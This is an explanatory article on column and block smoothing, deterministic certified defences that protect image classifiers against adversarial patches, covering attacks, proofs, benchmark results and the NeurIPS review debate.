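# Column and Block Smoothing: Deterministic Certificates Against Adversarial Patches

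## Patch attacks, certificates and smoothing

Column smoothing and block smoothing classify an image so that a small region of tampered pixels provably cannot change the answer. Both give a neural network many partial copies of the image. In column smoothing, each copy keeps one full-height vertical strip and blanks out the rest; in block smoothing, each copy keeps one square. The network labels every copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the answer. A tampered region of a given size can overlap only a known number of strips or squares, so it can change only that many votes. If the winning label has a large enough lead, it is certain that no region of that size could change the result.

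Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced column and block smoothing in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, and *MRCert* (2026) still treats their paper as the start of the smoothing line of patch defences. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), newer methods that cover up parts of the image, instead of keeping one part, now do better than smoothing on the usual measure, which is certifying the single top label.

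### Patch attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. Much of the research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount. That requires access to the image file or to whatever feeds the network, and someone who wants to fool the camera on a passing car usually has neither. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a physical attacker works with stickers or paint on an object that fills only part of the picture. The attacker therefore controls few pixels but can change them by any amount.

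Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, pasted a patch onto randomly chosen photographs, at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the probability that a network would answer "toaster". Because they averaged over many scenes, the finished patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. They printed it on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, a standard image classifier, reported a banana with 97% confidence before the patch was added and a toaster with 99% confidence afterwards. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well, so the patch does more than show the network a small toaster. However, on a phone app that the team had not trained against, the patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the image.

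Later patches were smaller. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used a square of 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the area, placed away from the main object. A single such patch reused across photographs made the network drop its original answer in 78.9% of attempts. This attack altered only image files. Eykholt and colleagues reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a road-sign classifier read it as the sign of their choice in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

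There are two fair reasons to doubt how dangerous patches are in practice. First, research teams have mostly attacked research models, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that very few had tried their stickers on the systems in commercial cars. Second, a strong patch tends to be conspicuous, as *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes. Brown and colleagues answered the second doubt by arguing that many systems run without anyone looking at each input, and that a person who does notice the sticker may take it for art.

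The certified defences turn all this into a precise game, which Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, lay out clearly. The attacker picks one contiguous region, here a square of m × m pixels, anywhere in the image, even on top of the object. Inside the square the attacker may set the pixels to any values; outside it nothing changes. If x is the original image, x″ the attacker's content and p a mask that equals 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

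x′ = (1 − p) · x + p · x″,

with the multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence, and wins by causing any wrong answer. The defender knows only an upper bound on the size of the square. A square also covers every other shape that fits inside it, so a guarantee against 5 × 5 squares holds for a 5-pixel disc or a short diagonal scratch. Stickers scattered over a whole sign are another matter, since they fall under the guarantee only if one square of the stated size contains them all.

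In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a square patch covering 3% of the pixels made an undefended ResNet-50, another standard network, misclassify 95.5% of the images in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

### Why tests against known attacks were not enough

The first defences tried to find the patch and neutralise it. Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, masked dense clusters of pixels that had an unusually strong influence on the network's output. Local gradient smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2019, damped regions where pixel values change sharply, as they tend to in adversarial patches. Both methods had good reported accuracy under attack.

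Chiang and colleagues then repeated the tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, this time with an attacker that took the defence into account. To attack local gradient smoothing, they computed the patch's gradients through the smoothing step. The masking step in digital watermarking has no usable gradient, so they kept it when running the network forwards and treated it as having no effect when working backwards. Against 42 × 42 patches, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% with local gradient smoothing and from 56% to 13% with digital watermarking. The attack was not at full strength, because the patch could sit only near the corners of the image.

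The earlier numbers are accurate, but they only measure robustness to the attacks that were tested. A defence that stops one attack may fail against another, and testing every possible patch is infeasible. A 5 × 5 patch can sit at 28 × 28 = 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and at each position its 25 pixels, with three colour values each and 256 levels per value, can be filled in more than 10^180 ways.

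The lesson has held up reasonably well. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) concludes that attackers who adapt to existing defences can still substantially bypass them, though it found some, including PAD, fairly resilient. *IAP* (2025), a patch attack, got past all six defences it was tested against.

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction on a given image stays the same under every attack of a stated kind. For patch attacks, it proves that the prediction will not change whatever an attacker puts in an m × m square, anywhere in the image. The proof does not depend on how the attacker chooses the patch. It applies only to that image and that kind of attack, so a certificate for 5 × 5 patches does not cover 10 × 10 patches.

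### Clean and certified accuracy

A certified classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share that it both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated patch size.

| Images | Answer without attack | Certificate for 5 × 5 | Counts as clean | Counts as certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | yes | yes | yes |
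| 6 to 8 | right | no | yes | no |
| 9 | wrong | yes | no | no |
| 10 | wrong | no | no | no |
| Total | | | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The classifier gives image 9 the wrong label and can prove that no patch will change it. The image counts toward neither clean accuracy nor certified accuracy, because both require a correct label and the certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same.

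The classifier has no proof for images 6 to 8, but there may be no attack that works on them either. Suppose someone runs the best attack they know, and it changes the answer on images 6 and 7 but fails on image 8. Accuracy under that attack is 60%. The classifier's accuracy against a perfect attacker lies somewhere between the certified 50% and the measured 60%. Certified accuracy is always a lower bound on this value, and accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound.

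Chiang and colleagues broke the earlier defences, then built the first certified defence against patches. Their method, interval bound propagation, lets each pixel under the patch range from black to white and fixes the others at their true values. It passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a lower and an upper bound on each class's score. The image is certified if, for every patch position, the lower bound for the right class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, their best network reached 30.3% certified accuracy and 47.8% clean accuracy.

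An undefended network in the same paper fell from 66.5% accuracy to 0.4% under a 5 × 5 patch attack, so a certified accuracy of 30.3% was a real gain. But the defended classifier had a clean accuracy of 47.8%, so it got more than half of ordinary photographs wrong even without an attack. The method was also slow to train. Training the larger network on all 784 patch positions would have taken almost 15 days, so the team trained it on a few positions at a time. They judged the defence "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

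### Smoothing and randomized ablation

Interval bound propagation has to track the attacker's influence through every layer of the network. Smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and analyzing only its inputs.

Smoothing can use any classifier as its base classifier. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by adding random noise, has the base classifier label each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. An attacker can often flip a single network's answer with a small change to the input, but flipping the vote is harder. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, any particular noisy copy of the attacked image could almost as easily have come from the original, so the base classifier receives nearly the same collection of copies in both cases. The vote can therefore move only by a bounded amount. For example, if an attack can shift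 at most 10% of the votes, a class that holds 65% before the attack still holds at least 55% after it, which is a majority, so the answer doesn't change.

How far the vote can move depends on the noise and the size of the attack, not on the internals of the base classifier, so smoothing works for networks far too large for layer-by-layer analysis. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound of this kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), for Gaussian noise on every pixel and attacks of limited overall size. Because the exact vote over all possible noisy copies cannot be computed, they estimated it from random samples.

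Adding noise to every pixel is a suitable defense against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. For an attacker who changes a few pixels drastically, *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) instead keeps a small number of randomly chosen pixels in each copy and replaces the others with a special value that means "no information". Such a copy is called an ablation. If an ablation of the attacked image keeps none of the pixels that the attacker changed, it is identical to the ablation of the original that keeps the same pixels, so the base classifier must give both the same label. The attacker can therefore influence only the ablations that keep at least one changed pixel.

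How many are those? For an image of d pixels, with k kept and r changed, the fraction of possible ablations that contain a changed pixel is

1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Levine and Feizi had good results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, when they kept 45 pixels. An attacker who changes 8 pixels then reaches about 38% of all possible ablations. A class must hold more than roughly 88% of the vote to be sure of keeping a majority afterwards. That is a demanding bar, and the classifier cleared it for more than half of the test images while labelling about 97% of unattacked digits correctly.

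The vote over all possible ablations can't be computed exactly, because there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784. Levine and Feizi instead drew 1,000 random ablations to find the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote, then lowered the estimate to allow for sampling error. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence. Sampling takes thousands of runs of the network per image, and the lowered estimate leaves some images uncertified that the true vote share would certify.

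### One strip or one square

A patch attack is a special case of the few-pixels attack, since a 5 × 5 patch changes at most 25 pixels. Randomized ablation does poorly on patches because it doesn't use the fact that those pixels are next to each other. Levine and Feizi, who had also developed randomized ablation, therefore kept a single connected piece of the image, either a strip or a square, instead of scattered pixels.

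There are few enough strips and squares that the classifier can evaluate all of them. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so if strips and squares may wrap around the edges, there are 32 strips of any given width and 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares of any given size, compared with the 10,000 or more random samples used by the earlier method. The classifier can therefore count the votes exactly, and the certificate is a proof that doesn't depend on sampling or a confidence level. This derandomization gave the paper its title. At about the same time, Zhang and colleagues developed a method similar to block smoothing, a network called Clipped BagNet that bases its predictions on small regions of the image.

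Levine and Feizi posted the paper in February 2020 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Their best classifier for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 used column smoothing and reached 57.58% certified accuracy and 83.82% clean accuracy on 5,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues, using interval bound propagation, reached 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy. Their network took about 15 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with about two and a half hours for column smoothing. On the simpler MNIST digits, interval bound propagation had the higher certified accuracy, 60.4% against 52.44%.

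## Certifying one image by classifying every ablation

Certifying an image requires the votes of all its ablations and Δ, the largest number of ablations that a single patch can touch. The votes come from running the base classifier on each ablation, which takes 32 runs for column smoothing on a CIFAR-10 image. Calculating Δ takes only simple counting, using the sizes of the image, the strip and the patch. The certificate is then a comparison of whole numbers.

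### The procedure

The defender first chooses a retained width s and trains a base classifier on ablations of that width. For an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, column smoothing then runs as follows.

1. Make w ablations, one for each starting column i. Ablation i keeps the s columns from i to i + s − 1 and sets every other pixel to the "no information" value.
2. Run the base classifier on each ablation. It gives every class a score between 0 and 1, and each class whose score exceeds the vote threshold θ receives one vote. An ablation can therefore vote for no class, for one or for several.
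3. Add up the votes n_c for each class c.
4. Return the class with the most votes. If classes tie, return the one with the smallest index, meaning the one that comes first in a fixed numbering of the classes.
5. Compare the winner's lead with 2Δ, and issue a certificate if the lead is large enough.

Block smoothing follows the same procedure, except that the first step makes one ablation for each of the h × w positions of the square's upper-left corner.

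Strips and squares that run past one edge of the image continue at the opposite edge. With s = 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, whose columns run from 0 to 31, the strip that starts at column 30 keeps columns 30, 31, 0 and 1, so the base classifier receives two columns from each side of the image. Levine and Feizi wrap the strips so that a patch in the centre is no more likely to hit one than a patch at the edge. Without wrapping, a certificate would still be possible but weaker, because there would be only 29 strips and a 5-pixel patch in the middle would touch 8 of them, or 28% of the vote. With wrapping, it touches 8 of 32, or 25%.

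The guarantee requires only that the base classifier be deterministic, so that the same ablation always gets the same votes. A defender can easily break this requirement by accident, because many networks contain batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs during training using statistics of the current batch. If the defender leaves that layer in training mode, the votes on a clean strip can depend on tampered strips in the same batch, and the proof below no longer applies.

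### How many ablations one patch can touch

Take a patch whose leftmost column is a, so that it covers columns a to a + m − 1. A strip that starts at column i covers columns i to i + s − 1. The two overlap exactly when the strip starts no later than the patch's last column and ends no earlier than the patch's first column:

i ≤ a + m − 1 and i + s − 1 ≥ a.

The starting column i can therefore be anything from a − s + 1 to a + m − 1. That range contains m + s − 1 whole numbers, so

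Δ = m + s − 1 for column smoothing.

With 5 × 5 patches and strips 4 pixels wide, a patch on columns 10 to 14 touches the 8 strips that start at columns 7 to 14. A patch at the left edge, on columns 0 to 4, also touches 8: the five that start at columns 0 to 4 and the three that wrap around from columns 29, 30 and 31. Because the strips wrap around, the number is the same for every patch position, provided that m + s − 1 is no larger than w. If it is larger, the patch touches every strip.

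A column certificate does not depend on the patch's height, so a certificate for 5 × 5 patches also holds against an attacker who changes a full-height band 5 pixels wide.

For block smoothing the same reasoning applies once horizontally and once vertically. A square overlaps the patch only if its starting column falls in the range above and its starting row falls in the corresponding range of rows. There are m + s − 1 choices for each, and every pair of choices gives a different square, so

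Δ = (m + s − 1)² for block smoothing.

Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an 8 × 8 pixel image, a 3 × 3 patch and 2 × 2 squares. The patch touches 4 × 4 = 16 of the 64 squares, or a quarter of them.

### The lead that proves a prediction

Let x be the image and x′ any version of it that differs only inside one m × m square. As with scattered pixels, an ablation that the square doesn't touch is identical for x and x′, so the base classifier casts the same votes on it. Only the touched ablations can vote differently, and there are at most Δ of them. Since one ablation gives a class at most one vote, the total of every class c obeys

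|n_c(x) − n_c(x′)| ≤ Δ.

This holds whether the ablations vote for one class, several or none.

Theorems 1 and 2 of Levine and Feizi's paper follow from this inequality. Theorem 1 covers blocks, with Δ = (m + s − 1)², and Theorem 2 covers columns, with Δ = m + s − 1. Both have the same form. Suppose that class c satisfies, for every other class c′,

n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 2Δ + [c > c′],

where the bracket equals 1 if c has the larger index and 0 otherwise. Then the classifier returns c on every image x′ that differs from x only within an m × m square.

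The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

n_c(x′) ≥ n_c(x) − Δ ≥ n_c′(x) + Δ + [c > c′] ≥ n_c′(x′) + [c > c′].

The first step holds because c loses at most Δ votes, the second by the condition of the theorem, and the third because the rival gains at most Δ votes. If the rival has the smaller index, the bracket is 1, so c stays at least one vote ahead. If the rival has the larger index, c has at least as many votes and wins any tie. This holds for every rival, so c remains the answer.

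The factor 2 appears because an attacker can turn a touched ablation's vote for c into a vote for the rival. c then loses a vote and the rival gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. A reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper gave the example that if a patch can affect 4 blocks, a lead of 8 is safe, because the attacker can move at most 4 votes from the first class to the second.

The tie rule makes no difference to most images, but the check must apply it correctly. Any fixed order of the classes works, as long as the classifier uses the same order on clean and attacked images. The check only needs to compare c with the runner-up. If several classes tie for second place, the runner-up must be the one with the smallest index, since that class is most likely to win a tie against c.

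The theorems are correct, but their published proofs contain two small errors. In the case where the rival class has the larger index, the appendix gives a tied vote to the rival, but the tie rule gives it to c, and the next inequality relies on that rule. Levine and Feizi also call the patch's reference point its upper-right corner, but the ranges in the proof are for the upper-left corner.

The guarantee also applies when the certified image is the one that has been tampered with. This matters in deployment, where the classifier receives only the image the camera delivers, not the clean original. Suppose that the delivered image is certified against m × m patches and that an attacker has altered one such square. The clean original differs from the delivered image only inside that square, so the classifier would have given the original the same label. An attacker who changes the label therefore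 always produces an image without a certificate. Many untouched images also lack a certificate, so a missing certificate doesn't prove tampering.

### Worked example

For a CIFAR-10 image with w = 32, strips of width 4 and patches of 5 × 5, Δ = 8. Suppose 25 strips vote for "ship", 5 vote for "airplane" and 2 vote for no class, and "airplane" has the smaller index. "Ship" needs at least 5 + 1 + 16 = 22 votes and has 25, so the image is certified. In the worst case, the attacker moves 8 votes from "ship" to "airplane", which leaves 17 for "ship" and 13 for "airplane".

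The table shows how the check behaves close to the limit, again with Δ = 8.

| Votes for the winner | Votes for the rival | Who wins a tie | Votes needed | Worst case after the attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | rival | 22 | 17 to 13 | yes |
| 22 | 5 | rival | 22 | 14 to 13 | yes |
| 21 | 5 | rival | 22 | 13 to 13 | no |
| 21 | 5 | winner | 21 | 13 to 13 | yes |
| 20 | 5 | winner | 21 | 12 to 13 | no |

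The same 32 votes also settle the question for every other patch size, without another run of the network. Let L be the winner's lead, reduced by 1 if the rival wins ties. The largest patch side that the image can withstand is then

m = ⌊L / 2⌋ − s + 1,

where the half brackets mean rounding down. In the first row, L = 20 − 1 = 19, so m = 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. The image is safe against 6 × 6 patches as well as 5 × 5 ones. For 7 × 7 patches Δ is 10, the winner would need 26 votes, and the certificate fails.

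Even if all 32 strips agree, the lead is only 32, so the check can't certify an image if Δ exceeds 16. Levine and Feizi therefore tested only widths at which the patch touches less than half of the ablations. For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, that allows columns up to 11 pixels wide and blocks up to 18.

An image that fails the check may still be safe. The attack in the last row works only if, at some patch position, all 8 touched strips voted for the winner and none for the rival. The attacker must then flip all of them to the rival, including the two in which the patch covers only one of four columns. The vote totals can't rule this out, so a check that uses only the totals must require a margin of 2Δ. A position-aware check, which counts the votes at risk at each patch position, can certify some images with smaller margins.

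### Enumeration against sampling

Enumeration has a second advantage besides removing the sampling error. Levine and Feizi measured the combined gain by testing column smoothing against 5 × 5 patches, once with randomly sampled strips and once with every strip.

The randomized version used the same two rounds of 1,000 and 10,000 samples as their work on scattered pixels. As engineering this makes no sense, since each of the 32 strips of a CIFAR-10 image comes up about 340 times, but it makes a clean experiment. They compared it with an enumerated version that used the simplest kind of voting, in which every strip votes for its highest-scoring class and no strip abstains. Each version got the retained width that suited it best. On the 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, enumeration certified 57.36% and sampling 50.38%. On MNIST the figures were 22.20% and 16.32%. (Those MNIST numbers are low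 because a strip of plain black background also has to vote for some digit. A vote threshold cures most of that.)

Two things differ between the versions. The obvious one is estimation error, which the randomized version allows for by lowering its estimate of the leading class's share. The other is the test that the lowered estimate goes into. The randomized version followed the recipe of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which estimates only the leading class's share, p, and then assumes the worst about the rest, namely that everything else belongs to a single rival with share 1 − p. Under that assumption the leading class keeps its place only if it keeps a majority, so the test is

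p > 0.5 + Δ / w.

Enumeration has the exact total of every class and can use the margin test, which looks only at the strongest actual rival.

Suppose the 32 votes split 22, 4, 3 and 3, with Δ = 8 as before. The lead is 18, and the margin test requires at least 16, or 17 if ties go to the rival, so the image passes. The majority test requires a share above 0.5 + 8/32 = 0.75, and the leading class has 22/32, about 0.69, so the image fails. The majority test counts the three rivals as one opponent, which could win 18 to 14 after the attack, but no single rival could get more than 4 + 8 = 12 votes.

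Levine and Feizi describe both effects. Estimation error matters little on images this small, although they list its removal first among the benefits of derandomization. For a share near 75% and 10,000 samples, the 95% lower bound lies about 0.7 percentage points below the measured share, while the true share changes in steps of one vote in 32, or 3.1 points. A class that passes the majority test with the minimum of 25 votes has a share of 78.1%, and an error of 0.7 points will almost never bring it down to 75%. The same is true for MNIST, where one vote in 28 is 3.6 points. Nearly all of the seven-point gap on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from the majority rule.

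The results at different widths fit this explanation. The next table gives the fewest votes with which a class can pass each test. The margin test figure is for the most favourable case, in which the remaining votes are spread evenly over the other nine classes and ties go to the winner. The certified accuracies are the ones Levine and Feizi report for CIFAR-10.

| Retained width s | Δ | Fewest votes, margin test | Fewest votes, majority test | Certified, enumeration | Certified, sampling | Gap in points |
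|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13 | 22 | 50.94% | 38.16% | 12.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 53.40% | 41.98% | 11.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 25 | 57.36% | 49.56% | 7.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 22 | 27 | 55.70% | 50.38% | 5.3 |
| 8 | 12 | 25 | 29 | 53.02% | 48.94% | 4.1 |
| 11 | 15 | 31 | 32 | 45.90% | 43.28% | 2.6 |

With narrow strips, a class can pass the margin test with far fewer votes than a majority test requires, and the difference in certified accuracy is large. At width 11, both tests require an almost unanimous vote, and the difference almost disappears.

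Sampling does not require the majority rule. In their earlier work on scattered pixels, Levine and Feizi also proved a margin version, with a lower bound for the leading class and an upper bound for every rival. They didn't use it in their experiments because all the bounds must hold at once, so each gets looser as the number of classes grows. By a rough calculation, the bounds for ten classes and 10,000 samples would together be off by about two percentage points, which is less than one vote in 32. A sampled margin test would probably have recovered most of the gap on CIFAR-10. It would have done worse on ImageNet because there are a thousand classes and, at a width of 224 pixels, one vote is worth less than half a point.

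The majority rule also loses little when one other class gets nearly all the remaining votes, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found to be typical for Gaussian noise. With strips of photographs, the wrong votes seem to be more scattered, because a strip of sky and a strip of grass can lead the classifier to quite different wrong classes.

Abstention further widens the gap between the tests. Suppose 19 strips vote for the right class, 2 vote for a rival and 11 abstain. The lead of 17 is enough for the margin test whichever way ties go. The majority test counts the 11 abstentions as votes for the rival, which gives the right class a share of only 59%. The vote threshold therefore works well with enumeration, because abstaining on an uninformative strip helps under the margin test but not under the majority test.

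With enumeration, the certificate also applies to the classifier that actually runs. With sampling, it applies to an ideal vote over all possible copies, which nobody computes. The classifier in use draws a fresh sample for each image and abstains if the sample doesn't clearly separate the top classes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* warns that an attack just inside the certified limit can leave the leading class barely above one half, so the sampled classifier will often abstain even though that class still wins the ideal vote. A column-smoothing classifier computes the full vote every time, so its certificate applies to the answer it returns.

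At about the same time as Levine and Feizi, Rosenfeld and colleagues also removed the randomness from smoothing, but to defend against an attacker who flips labels in the training data. Levine and Feizi note that this method computes the vote with a formula instead of running every case, and that the formula applies directly only to linear classifiers. Classifying every strip works for a deep network of any design, provided that the number of strips is small.

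### The dispute over novelty

The mathematics is elementary, and the NeurIPS reviewers of Levine and Feizi's paper disagreed about whether that was a problem. The first saw no technical contribution, calling both theorems "simple counting arguments" and derandomization a side-effect, since anyone with so few ablations would run them all. The second thought both new ideas fairly straightforward and the novelty borderline, but leaned towards acceptance because of the results. The third called the method extremely simple and said this was perhaps a plus.

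In their reply, the two researchers conceded that the technique was simple but argued that it deserved attention because it achieved the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a wide margin and the first patch certificates at the scale of ImageNet. They also counted both the structured ablations and the derandomization as contributions. The reply persuaded the second reviewer, who raised the score to 7, and the third, who shared the worry about novelty but judged the paper probably good enough to accept. The first reviewer was not persuaded and objected that the good results came from applying a very similar defence to a slightly different problem.

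The first reviewer is right that the proofs need only counting and three inequalities, but calling the enumeration a "side-effect" understates its importance. Enumeration is possible only because the method keeps one connected piece of the image instead of scattered pixels. The seven-point gain on CIFAR-10 is also real, even if most of it comes from the better test that exact totals make possible. The reviewers had reason to overlook this, because the comparison between enumeration and sampling was originally only in the supplementary material. The second reviewer asked for it in the main text, and the published version has it there.

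The area chair agreed that the idea was "not technically deep" but recommended accepting the paper because Levine and Feizi's simple approach had strong results and their ideas should carry over to other areas.

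## Choosing what to keep: scattered pixels, blocks or columns

The counting argument works for any rule that keeps part of an image and blanks out the rest, so the defender can choose the rule. The choice determines how much of the image the base classifier sees. It also determines the touched share, the fraction of ablations that one patch can overlap, and a certified class must lead by twice that share. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes this trade-off as common to a family of patch defences. If each part of a network sees only a small region, a patch corrupts few parts, but every part has less information to work with. The paper cites the defence PatchGuard, which reached 54.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, where ordinary networks can exceed 80%.

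A good rule therefore shows the base classifier as much useful image content as possible for a given share of selections that the attacker can touch. Keeping random pixels does badly by this standard against a patch.

### How often a patch hits scattered pixels

Randomized ablation treats an m × m patch as m² changed pixels. When each ablation keeps k random pixels of an h × w image, the formula for scattered pixels gives a touched share of

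1 − C(hw − m², k) / C(hw, k).

This share is roughly km²/hw, the average number of kept pixels that fall inside the patch. Levine and Feizi give the approximation for k and m² both much smaller than hw, but it also needs km² to be much smaller than hw. With 25 kept pixels and a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, km²/hw is 0.61 and the exact share is 0.465. The approximation is too high because many ablations keep several pixels inside the patch, and it counts each of those pixels.

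For structured ablations, dividing Δ by the number of ablations gives

(m + s − 1)² / hw for blocks and (m + s − 1) / w for columns.

In Levine and Feizi's 8 × 8 example, a 3 × 3 patch touches a quarter of the 2 × 2 blocks. If each ablation keeps four random pixels instead, the patch touches 46.3% of the ablations (1 − C(55, 4)/C(64, 4) = 0.463).

Both ablations keep the same amount of the image, and the difference comes from how often the patch overlaps the kept pixels. For a fixed ablation, the patch can take 64 positions, wrapping around the edges. It covers a single kept pixel in 9 of those positions, and at least one of four widely separated pixels in 4 × 9 = 36. It touches a 2 × 2 block in only 16, because most positions that cover one pixel of the block also cover its neighbours. Four random pixels average about 30, because some of them lie near each other.

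The gap widens as the patch and the kept area grow. Levine and Feizi show that the share of ablations touching the patch is below 4 · max(m², k)/hw for blocks and below 2 · max(hm, k)/hw for columns, where k is the number of kept pixels. The share for these structured ablations grows with the larger of the two areas, while the share for random pixels at first grows with their product. On a 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph with a 42 × 42 patch, keeping 35 random pixels is enough for more than half of the ablations to touch the patch. A column 25 pixels wide, the width Levine and Feizi used on ImageNet, keeps 7,475 pixels, and 22% of such columns touch the patch.

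### Random pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Levine and Feizi tested their earlier method against 5 × 5 patches, treating the patch as any other set of 25 changed pixels. Under the majority test they used, even a unanimous vote cannot be certified once the touched share reaches one half. On CIFAR-10 the share is 49.1% with 27 kept pixels and 50.4% with 28, so neither this test nor the margin test can certify an image when more than 27 of its 1,024 pixels are kept.

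With 25 pixels kept, the leading class needs more than 96.5% of the vote for certification. The classifier reached this threshold with the correct label on 13.28% of images. At 50 pixels, the next setting tested, the patch touches 72% of the ablations, so no image can be certified. MNIST images are smaller, and certification is possible with at most 21 pixels. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 7.58% with 5 pixels, 0.10% with 20 and zero with 25, and the 5-pixel classifier labelled only 32.44% of unattacked digits correctly.

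The next table compares keeping random pixels with keeping blocks or columns that contain a similar number of pixels. For blocks and columns, it uses the vote threshold that certified the most images.

| Kept part (CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 patch) | Pixels kept | Touched share | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 25 | 46.5% | 68.28% | 13.28% |
| Block, side 5 | 25 | 7.9% | 56.98% | 39.64% |
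| Column, width 1 | 32 | 15.6% | 72.58% | 50.94% |
| Random pixels | 125 | 96% | 83.82% | 0% |
| Column, width 4 | 128 | 25% | 84.04% | 58.08% |
| Block, side 12 | 144 | 25% | 86.38% | 56.08% |

Random pixels work well for classification and fail only as protection against a patch. With 25 pixels per ablation, they give a clean accuracy 11 points higher than a 5 × 5 block does, presumably because a scattered sample picks up colours from all over the picture. With about 125 pixels, they do as well as a column of width 4. The comparison slightly favours the structured ablations, since the random version also had to allow for sampling error, but a better estimate would not make random pixels protective when the patch touches 96% of the ablations.

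### What the patch certificate gives up

The random-pixel certificate covers much more than patches. The 13.28% of images certified with 25 kept pixels are safe against any 25 changed pixels, wherever they lie. Column smoothing can't certify against 25 scattered pixels, because eight changed pixels, for example in columns 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 28, touch every strip of width 4 and give the attacker control of the entire vote. Against blocks of side 12, nine pixels in a three-by-three grid across the image are enough.

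A column certificate also covers a little scattered damage. One changed pixel touches 4 strips of width 4, so two pixels touch at most 8, the same number as a 5 × 5 patch. Every image certified against 5 × 5 patches is therefore also safe against any two changed pixels. With blocks of side 12, a 5 × 5 patch touches 256 blocks and two distant pixels touch 288, so the same certificate covers only one changed pixel.

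The pixel certificate's extra coverage has no use against one sticker on a sign, because the sticker is a single patch. Several separate stickers, or dirt spread over a lens, are cases where it can matter. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a defence against several patches at once, criticises column and block smoothing for not covering such cases and gives the example of medical images, where artifacts may be irregular and spread over several regions.

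Researchers have continued to study scattered-pixel attacks separately from patches. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) reports better certificates than random ablation for most attack sizes in few-pixel attacks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. It also describes a scheme by Hammoudeh and Lowd that divides the image into groups of equally spaced pixels. Each pixel belongs to one group, so changing one pixel can affect only one group. A 5 × 5 patch can affect up to 25 groups, so even spacing is better suited to scattered pixels than to patches.

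Random ablation had a median certificate of 16 pixels on ImageNet in Levine and Feizi's 2019 paper, the area of a 4 × 4 patch. The 42 × 42 patch used in later ImageNet tests covers 1,764 pixels.

### Columns against blocks

Columns and blocks are much closer to each other in certified accuracy than either is to random pixels. At their best settings for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, columns of width 4 certified 58.08% of the validation images and blocks of side 12 certified 56.08%. The patch touches exactly 25% of the possible positions in both cases (8 of 32 columns and 256 of 1,024 blocks), which makes the comparison unusually direct. The two-point gap is 100 of the 5,000 validation images, a small difference when the settings are the best of several dozen, and Levine and Feizi call the effect small on CIFAR-10. The column classifier also needs far fewer runs of the network per image.

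Blocks lose despite showing more of the picture. For a square image w pixels wide and a touched share p, the number of pixels in a block minus the number in a column with the same share is

(m − 1)² + w(m − 1)(1 − 2√p).

At p = 25% the second term is zero, and the block keeps 144 pixels, (m − 1)² = 16 more than the column's 128. The block's advantage grows at smaller shares. Above about 32%, for this image and patch size, the column keeps more. The table pairs columns and blocks with nearly equal touched shares, again at the best vote threshold for each.

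| Column | Touched share | Pixels | Clean | Certified | Block | Touched share | Pixels | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 32 | 72.58% | 50.94% | 9 | 16.5% | 81 | 78.42% | 53.88% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 128 | 84.04% | 58.08% | 12 | 25.0% | 144 | 86.38% | 56.08% |
| 7 | 34.4% | 224 | 89.48% | 54.36% | 15 | 35.3% | 225 | 90.92% | 53.44% |
| 11 | 46.9% | 352 | 92.18% | 46.08% | 18 | 47.3% | 324 | 93.44% | 33.98% |

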